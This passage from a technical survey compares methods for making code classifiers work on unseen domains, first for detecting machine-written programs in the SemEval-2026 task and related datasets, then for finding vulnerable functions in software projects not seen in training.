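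where D measures how much the predicted probabilities for two versions differ. They also mask 15% of the tokens at random. This approach needs no domain labels, but the researchers have to know which edits should leave the verdict unchanged.

Their system scored 0.993 in validation and 0.845 in testing, which seems to be the best result here. However, their reported per-class precision and recall imply that about half of their test programs were machine-written. The detector correctly classified 93.8% of machine-written and 76.0% of human-written programs. At those rates, its macro-F1 would be about 0.77 on the official sample's mix of classes. Wrongly flagging almost a quarter of human-written programs would also be a serious problem in a university.

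Chauhan and Nur removed the consistency loss only in a validation experiment, where macro-F1 fell by 0.5 points. They expect a larger drop on new languages but did not measure it. Removing the loss could even improve detection on new languages, because it discourages the detector from using variable names, which Orel, Azizov and colleagues found to be a cue to AI authorship that works across languages.

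Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, fine-tuned CodeBERT and scored 0.737 on the official test, placing sixth. The organisers' baseline used the same encoder and scored 0.305, so much of the baseline's poor performance is avoidable without a larger model. Ispas and Nisioi trained three versions, each on two of the three languages, and set the threshold on the third. They also balanced languages and classes, split long programs into chunks, and sometimes removed comments, import statements or literal values during training. They did not test these components separately.

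Part of the gain presumably came from the threshold. Ispas and Nisioi averaged a threshold from the held-out languages with one from 1,000 training programs that a simple classifier had misjudged. They also set separate thresholds for individual languages and credit them with narrowing the gap between familiar and new languages. But these separate thresholds came from training programs, which cover only Python, C++ and Java, so they help little with the other five languages. On a labelled part of the test data, the CodeBERT detector was wrong on 14% of C++ and Java programs, 19% of C programs and 20% of JavaScript programs.

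Creo, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *COODetect at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, computed scores from lexical, structural and symbolic features, then normalised them within each language, without using labels, to remove differences between languages. Their system scored 0.602. This normalisation resembles domain adaptation and can fail for the same reason as DANN. If 20% of Go programs and 60% of PHP programs were machine-written, PHP programs should score higher on average, and giving both languages the same average would remove a real difference.

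The largest improvement over the baseline on the official test came from a much larger model. Berdichevsky, Nahum-Gefen and Ben-Zaken (2026), in *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, asked Qwen language models whether a program was machine-generated and compared the probabilities of the answers "0" and "1". They then fine-tuned the models on this question. To keep the models from specialising in Python, they used the same number of programs for each combination of language and class, about 55,000 in total. They also used a low learning rate and at most one pass through the data.

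| Macro-F1 | Official test, before fine-tuning | Official test, after | Validation, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 0.436 | 0.450 | 0.991 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.508 | 0.760 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.449 | 0.789 | 0.996 |

Berdichevsky and colleagues point out that all the models beat the 0.305 baseline even before fine-tuning. That baseline is low, since always answering "human" would also beat it if the full test set resembles the sample. In validation, the 72-billion-parameter model almost always answered "human", recognising only 3.5% of the machine-written programs.

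The team could not have identified the best model from validation scores with any confidence, because the smallest and largest models differ by 0.005 in validation and by 0.339 on the test. Their official entry used the 32-billion-parameter model and scored 0.730 because they had chosen a poor checkpoint. Choosing another checkpoint after the competition raised the score to 0.760.

According to Berdichevsky and colleagues, larger models do better because they keep more of their general knowledge during fine-tuning. Size alone does not guarantee a top result. Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026), in *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, also fine-tuned language models and describe their entry as competitive but significantly behind the best.

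### What metric learning added in Droid

Metric learning trains a model to shape the distances between representations, as a triplet loss does. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a much broader dataset, which the competition's organisers later drew on. The dataset contains over a million programs and covers seven programming languages, 43 language models and three settings. Besides human-written and machine-written code, it includes programs that a person began and a model completed or rewrote, and machine-written programs designed to look human-written.

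The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of ModernBERT with and without a triplet loss based on class labels. The two-class task separates human-written from machine-written code, the three-class task adds jointly written code, and the four-class task adds the disguised programs. The scores are F1 averages weighted by class size.

| | Base, without → with triplet loss | Large, without → with triplet loss |
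|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 99.14 → 99.15 | 99.18 → 99.22 |
| Three classes | 90.51 → 93.86 | 94.07 → 94.43 |
| Four classes | 89.63 → 92.52 | 92.65 → 93.14 |

The triplet loss added at most 0.04 points with two classes, where there was almost no room for improvement. With three and four classes, it added about 3 points for the smaller model and less than half a point for the larger one.

The 3.35-point gain on three classes may be an overestimate, because the baseline score of 90.51 is hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper. In that experiment, the base model without the triplet loss scores between 90.99 and 94.43 on each language, averaging 93.56. Against that average, the gain would be only 0.3 points, close to that of the large model.

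All of these figures come from test programs with the same languages, settings and generators as the training data. The experiments on unseen languages and settings used only the model without the triplet loss. Khamitov cites Droid as evidence that contrastive learning provides consistent gains, but Droid does not test whether those gains extend to new languages or settings.

### New languages and new settings

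Droid's experiments on transfer separate the two kinds of shift. The researchers trained the base model on one setting, with all the languages, and tested it on the others:

| F1 on two classes, by training setting | General-purpose code | Algorithm problems | Research and data science |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose code | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Algorithm problems | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research and data science | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
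| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

They also trained it on one language at a time, with all the settings. A model trained only on Java scored between 94.6 and 96.4 on C/C++, C# and Go, but 80.3 on JavaScript and 75.6 on Python. A model trained only on Python scored between 80.3 and 88.8 on the other languages. The average score was 86.1 over all pairs of different languages and 55.9 over all pairs of different settings, so changing the setting lowered the score much more than changing the language.

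An older detector shows that good results on unseen data in one evaluation may not carry over to another dataset. *CoDet-M4* (2025) introduced a framework for detecting AI-written code and tested it on unseen generators, settings and languages. When Orel, Paul and colleagues ran its detector on their own data, its two-class F1 averaged only 48.0 across six language groups. After they fine-tuned it on Droid's training data, the average rose to 99.1. More varied training data therefore closed the gap on these languages, but none of them were still new to the detector.

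*AICD Bench* confirms that the setting matters in a task close to Subtask A. Orel, Azizov and colleagues again trained detectors on algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++, then divided a million test programs by language and setting. The table gives the average macro-F1 over all detectors.

| | Languages seen in training | New languages |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm problems | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Other settings | 0.20 | 0.21 |

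A new language lowered the average by 0.21 and a new setting by 0.43. In a new setting, a new language made no further difference. Orel, Azizov and colleagues attribute this to differences in convention. Research code, for example, often contains long explanatory comments, while solutions to algorithm problems have few.

Some of the drop may instead come from the decision threshold. Always choosing the larger class scores 0.438 over the whole test set, which implies that about 78% of the programs are human-written. Six of the nine detectors based on traditional classifiers scored exactly 0.180, the same as always answering "machine" on this mix. An average of 0.20 in new settings therefore suggests that most detectors labelled nearly every program there as machine-written. The researchers do not report the class mix in each of the four parts, and a lower share of machine-written code would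 reduce such a detector's score further.

None of the detectors trained on a single setting beat the 0.438 scored by always choosing the larger class. The best, an SVM using word frequencies, scored 0.431, and the six fine-tuned encoders scored between 0.255 and 0.341. Two general-purpose language models with no training on the task did better, scoring between 0.549 and 0.623 on a 5% sample of the data.

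### What language labels could reveal

The competition data contains at least one shortcut that domain labels could expose. Ispas and Nisioi report that machine-written training programs average 1,053 characters, compared with 600 for human-written ones. This difference comes from Python, since human-written programs are longer on average in C++ and Java. Because Python makes up 91.5% of the data, a model trained with ERM can lower its loss by classifying long programs as machine-written. Programs average 1,421 characters in the test set and 837 in the training set, so this shortcut may contribute to the false alarms.

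If each language were treated as a domain, IRM would penalise reliance on length, because the link between length and class reverses across languages. Contrastive pairs across languages would discourage it for the same reason. DANN would help less, because the unequal class rates would limit its accuracy if it used the unlabelled test programs as its target. A class-conditional version would need guessed labels, which could be unreliable because an ordinary CodeBERT detector flags at least 47% of the human-written programs in the sample as AI-written.

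A habit that competitive programmers share across Python, C++ and Java would still count as stable under IRM and cross-language pairs, even if it disappears in a new setting. Because the change of setting causes most of the drop in performance, a method that removed every language-specific shortcut might still gain little on the official test.

Droid's data is labelled by both language and setting, which would allow a more informative experiment. Researchers could train on two settings, hold out the third, and compare each invariance method with ERM on the same class-balanced data. They would also need to set every method's threshold by the same rule, without using labels from the held-out setting.

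## Finding vulnerable code in software projects not seen in training

A vulnerability detector predicts whether a function in source code contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit, such as a write past the end of a buffer. Developers want to run it on new projects in which nobody has labelled any flaws. Researchers therefore train on some projects and test on others, treating each project as a domain.

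### What changes between projects

Programmers in different projects name their variables differently and call different libraries, and the flaws differ in frequency and type.

Models that detect vulnerable code can use the names in it as shortcuts. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (Rahman, Ceka and colleagues, 2023) describes a function with a memory leak that CodeBERT rated 95% likely to be vulnerable. Giving its variables names typical of harmless functions lowered the rating to 23%, although the leak was still there. Across Devign, a dataset drawn from the FFmpeg and QEMU projects, such misleading names lowered CodeBERT's F1 from 0.61 to 0.52, while random names had no effect.

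DANN and same-class pairs from different projects both discourage names that identify a project, while IRM penalises names whose link to flaws varies between projects. But names may explain only a small part of the problem. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026), the area under the precision-recall curve fell from about 0.64 on a random split to about 0.43 when simple detectors trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. Renaming the identifiers recovered at most 0.03. (Part of the fall may reflect a different share of vulnerable functions, because that share sets the score of a random ranking.)

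If flaws are more common in some projects than in others, this violates DANN's assumption but not that of class-conditional pairing. Pairing has trouble when projects contain different types of flaw. If one project mostly has buffer overflows and another mostly has memory leaks, pairing aligns vulnerable functions that have little in common. IRM can tolerate both differences if each pattern signals a flaw equally reliably in every project. None of the methods can supply knowledge of a library that is absent from training. In experiments on 17 Java projects, *Explaining the Contributing Factors for Vulnerability Detection in Machine Learning* (2024) found that transfer depended on how much the signatures of vulnerabilities differed between domains.

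### Adversarial alignment, 2019–2022

Early work on this task used adversarial domain adaptation between pairs of projects. The SCDAN method showed in 2019 that this was feasible, and a 2020 successor tried to prevent mode collapse, in which adversarial training maps varied inputs to nearly the same features. *Cross Project Software Vulnerability Detection via Domain Adaptation and Max-Margin Principle* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2022) then added a classifier designed for data in which vulnerable code is rare.

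Replacing the names of variables and functions with placeholders such as "var1" removed much of the difference in naming before training. A recurrent network then processed each function's statements in both directions to produce a representation, and a domain classifier was trained to distinguish the source and target projects. The final classifier was a linear boundary in an expanded feature space, placed as far as possible from the source project's vulnerable functions while also separating the unlabelled target functions from the origin.

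The labelled source was FFmpeg, VLC or Pidgin, and the target was an image library, either LibPNG or LibTIFF. Training used 80% of the target's functions, without their labels, and testing used the other 20%.

| F1 on the target project | No adaptation | DANN | 2020 method (best version) | Max-margin method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin to LibPNG | 66.7% | 76.9% | 82.4% | 87.5% |
| FFmpeg to LibPNG | 75.0% | 84.2% | 90.4% | 93.3% |
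| VLC to LibPNG | 54.6% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| FFmpeg to LibTIFF | 52.9% | 62.1% | 68.8% | 72.7% |
| Pidgin to LibTIFF | 56.4% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 72.7% |

DANN gained 3 to 16 points over the unadapted network, and the max-margin method gained another 9 to 13. These gains are much larger than DANN's in most of the sentiment experiments, but they are based on very few vulnerable functions, since a fifth of LibPNG contains about 9 and a fifth of LibTIFF about 16.

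Nguyen and colleagues say that they averaged five runs, yet their percentages for transfer from Pidgin to LibTIFF exactly match what single samples of 100 functions would give. In those samples, DANN would have found 8 of 11 flaws and the max-margin method 12 of 13, each with 8 false alarms. If the figures did come from single samples, the two methods classified different sets of functions, and finding two more flaws would have raised DANN's F1 from 59% to 69%.

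The alignment must also have been loose, because only 0.5% of Pidgin's functions are vulnerable, compared with 10% of LibTIFF's. If the two projects' feature distributions had matched exactly, a detector that made no errors on Pidgin would have flagged 0.5% of LibTIFF's functions and found at most one in twenty of the vulnerable ones.

Much of the improvement did not need alignment. Without the domain classifier, the max-margin classifier scored 69.2% on FFmpeg to LibTIFF, seven points above DANN, and tied with DANN on FFmpeg to LibPNG. The researchers also tried oversampling the vulnerable functions and adjusting for class frequencies, but only in combination with the adversarial methods. The unadapted network had no correction for class imbalance, so the table cannot show how much such a correction alone would have improved its score.

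### DiverseVul and 95 unseen projects

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, tested transfer on a much larger scale. They collected 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 other functions in C and C++ from 797 projects, and combined them with five earlier datasets. They held out 95 projects and fine-tuned several pretrained models on the rest. CodeT5 Small, a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on code, had an F1 of about 49% on projects seen in training and 9.4% on the unseen ones. Labelling every function as vulnerable would have given an F1 of about 7% on the unseen projects.

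Vulnerable functions were rarer in the unseen projects, but this explains only part of the drop. The reported error rates imply that 3.6% of functions in those projects were vulnerable, compared with 7.9% in a random sample of the combined data. On the random sample, CodeT5 Small detected 42% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 3.9% of harmless ones, for an F1 of 45%. With the same error rates, its F1 on the unseen projects would have been about 34%. The rest of the drop came mainly from missed vulnerable functions, as the model detected only 7% of them in the unseen projects.

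Chen and colleagues tried simple remedies, which are useful baselines for any invariance method:

| F1 on unseen projects | CodeBERT | PolyCoder | CodeT5 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier datasets only | 6.2% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| With DiverseVul added | 11.9% | 11.4% | 9.4% |
| Also sampling every project equally often | 7.2% | 6.6% | 8.4% |
| Also weighting vulnerable functions more heavily (without equal sampling) | 14.7% | 13.6% | 17.2% |

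More data helped ten of the eleven models tested, and class weighting helped all three models tested with it. Sampling equally from each project used the project labels but made every score worse, perhaps because it repeated the few flaws in small projects too often.

Unlike balancing the classes separately in each project, using one class weight for all projects would also be compatible with IRM, because it multiplies the odds of a flaw by the same factor in every project.

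### Averaging out names

Rahman and colleagues used a causal adjustment instead of domain labels. Their method, CausalVul, trains a classifier on a function's representation together with low-level features from a second function. The second function has the same vulnerability label as the first and shares variable or library-function names with it. To classify a new function, CausalVul averages the predictions over the low-level features of 40 randomly chosen training functions, so that names have less influence.

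The encoders were trained on one dataset and tested on another, with results averaged over three seeds. When they were trained on Devign and tested on Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions from many projects, F1 rose by 1 to 2 points for two of the three encoders. In the opposite direction, the gains were 7 to 10 points for CodeBERT, up to 4 for GraphCodeBERT and 6 to 14 for UniXcoder.

The baseline was default fine-tuning without class weights, which makes the larger gains hard to interpret. Fewer than 6% of Big-Vul's functions are vulnerable, compared with about half of Devign's. A model trained on Big-Vul can therefore raise its F1 on Devign just by flagging more functions. Flagging every function would give an F1 of at least 0.63, higher than the 0.61 CodeBERT reached when trained on Devign itself.

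### Pairing flaws with their fixes

Several papers from 2026 compare a vulnerable function with its repaired version. The two versions come from the same project and share the same style and most of their text, so features that identify the project cannot distinguish them.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber-JEV*, use such pairs to deal with an extreme difference in class rates. Their reference data contained 197 vulnerable and 5,026 harmless functions, while 17 public archives supplied 3,357 vulnerable functions and no harmless ones. When they pooled everything, a model could predict the label by recognising the source. They therefore grouped each vulnerable function with its repaired version and up to two unchanged functions from the same file. The loss for a group is

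ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − s₀,

where s₀ is the score of the vulnerable function and j runs over all members of the group. If the model recognises the project and raises every score in the group by the same amount, the loss does not change. Ordinary cross-entropy on the reference data keeps scores comparable between projects.

A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned and then tested on 7,270 functions from 57 projects absent from training. The metrics were AUROC and, for three sets of pairs, the share in which the vulnerable version scored higher than the repaired one.

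| | AUROC | 271 pairs | 72 pairs | 309 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, pooled sources | 0.602 | 40.6% | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary training, reference data | 0.804 | 32.8% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Adjustment for each source's class rates | 0.825 | 28.4% | 23.6% | 36.6% |
| Ordinary training, all grouped data | 0.784 | 55.7% | 76.4% | 46.0% |
| Cyber-JEV | 0.814 | 47.6% | 62.5% | 52.4% |

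The comparison with ordinary training on the reference data is reasonably fair, because both methods use the same model, optimiser and number of passes, and average results over five seeds. Cyber-JEV's advantage in AUROC is only 0.010, which is smaller than the spread across its seeds (0.795 to 0.820). Adjusting for class rates did slightly better.

The gains on pairs are much larger, at 15 to 29 points, but the new data may matter more than the contrastive loss. Ordinary training on the grouped data beat Cyber-JEV on two of the three sets of pairs, though it had a lower AUROC. Cyber-JEV still did slightly worse than chance on the 271 pairs from the largest project benchmark.

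Zhao and colleagues did not run group DRO, IRM or DANN, arguing that these methods need both classes in every source. Positives make up 4% of the reference data and 100% of the archives. If a DANN matched the feature distributions of the two exactly, its error rates on them would sum to at least 96 percentage points, because the sum cannot be lower than the difference in positive rates.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) tested the supervised contrastive loss by training CodeBERT on vulnerable and repaired functions, with four complete pairs in each batch. Adding the loss raised overall accuracy from 60.5% to 61.4%, a difference of about 15 functions in 1,690. It also raised the false alarm rate on repaired functions from 39.5% to 41.9%.

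On projects absent from training, accuracy with the contrastive loss was 51.7%, lower than for new repair patterns or for vulnerabilities disclosed later. The model classified both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly in only 18.9% of pairs. Together, these figures imply that it gave both versions the same label in about two-thirds of pairs, so it mostly failed to distinguish them. Ievtushenko and colleagues instead conclude that the model systematically misjudges repairs, because independent guessing would get both versions right in 25% of pairs. They do not report ordinary training separately for unseen projects, so it is unclear whether the contrastive loss helped there.

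*PatchCon* (Lu, Rostami Mazrae and Lagaisse, 2026) gave extra weight to negative pairs made up of vulnerable code and its repaired version. Its pairwise accuracy was 0.326, compared with 0.206 for the best baseline reproduced in the paper. All the data came from the Linux kernel, so the result does not show transfer between projects.

*How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) attributes false alarms in transfer between programming languages to memorised surface cues. *MulVuln* (2025) combines a shared model with language-specific parameters and reports better results than thirteen other detectors on data from seven languages. Its design is closer to DEER's domain-specific experts than to invariance training.

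### Function length as a shortcut that transfers

Longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable. In PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of the training functions are vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found that ranking the test functions by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.813, close to CodeBERT's 0.836.

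Function length also helps predict vulnerability in new projects, with an AUROC of 0.688 in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. A contrastive loss that pairs functions of the same class from different projects would therefore not discourage a model from using length, and removing length could lower scores on the usual evaluations. Length fails when a detector has to tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version, because most repairs add checks and make the function longer. CodeBERT gave the vulnerable version the higher score in only 41.9% of PrimeVul's test pairs.

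Contrastive training on such pairs did not solve this problem. SVulD, an earlier method that pushes the two versions' representations apart, scored at most 39.7%, while ordinary training of the same encoder scored 42.7%. SVulD's loss does not specify which version should receive the higher score. Group DRO with length bands as groups reached 44.1%.

Bian and colleagues' method reached a pair score of 59.4% by training the model to score the vulnerable version higher and averaging each prediction over a fixed set of lengths, but its AUROC fell to 0.806. The method includes an auxiliary classifier inspired by IRM, with length bands as domains. Removing this classifier together with another auxiliary loss lowered the pair score to 54.9%, so the classifier's separate contribution is unknown. PrimeVul divides its data by time rather than by project, so these results do not measure transfer to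 unseen projects.

### Label noise, copied code and rare flaws

Most of these datasets label a function as vulnerable if a programmer changed it in a commit that fixed a vulnerability. Such commits often change harmless functions too. Chen and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that only 60% of the "vulnerable" labels in DiverseVul were correct, and only 25% in Big-Vul. If the "harmless" labels were all correct, a perfect detector measured against these labels would have an F1 of 75% on DiverseVul and 40% on Big-Vul.

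Label noise differs between projects. Many of Big-Vul's errors come from Chromium and Android commits that had nothing to do with security. A real sign of a flaw will look less reliable in those projects, so IRM may penalise it.

Copied code can make transfer look easier than it is, because a detector may have memorised the label of a function that reappears in the test project. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders, as Nguyen and colleagues did, also turns functions that differ only in those details into exact copies. Removing related code can leave few examples. After Zhao and colleagues excluded training functions connected to the evaluation data by project, vulnerability record, commit or close textual similarity, their reference data had only 197 vulnerable functions.

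Vulnerable functions are rare, which makes it hard to measure which cues are stable across projects. DiverseVul has an average of 24 vulnerable functions per project, and many projects have fewer because Linux alone supplies about a fifth of the commits. If a genuine cue appears in 75% of vulnerable functions, its observed frequency in a sample of 24 has a standard error of about nine percentage points. That is nearly as large as the ten-point difference that reveals the shortcut in the two-domain example.
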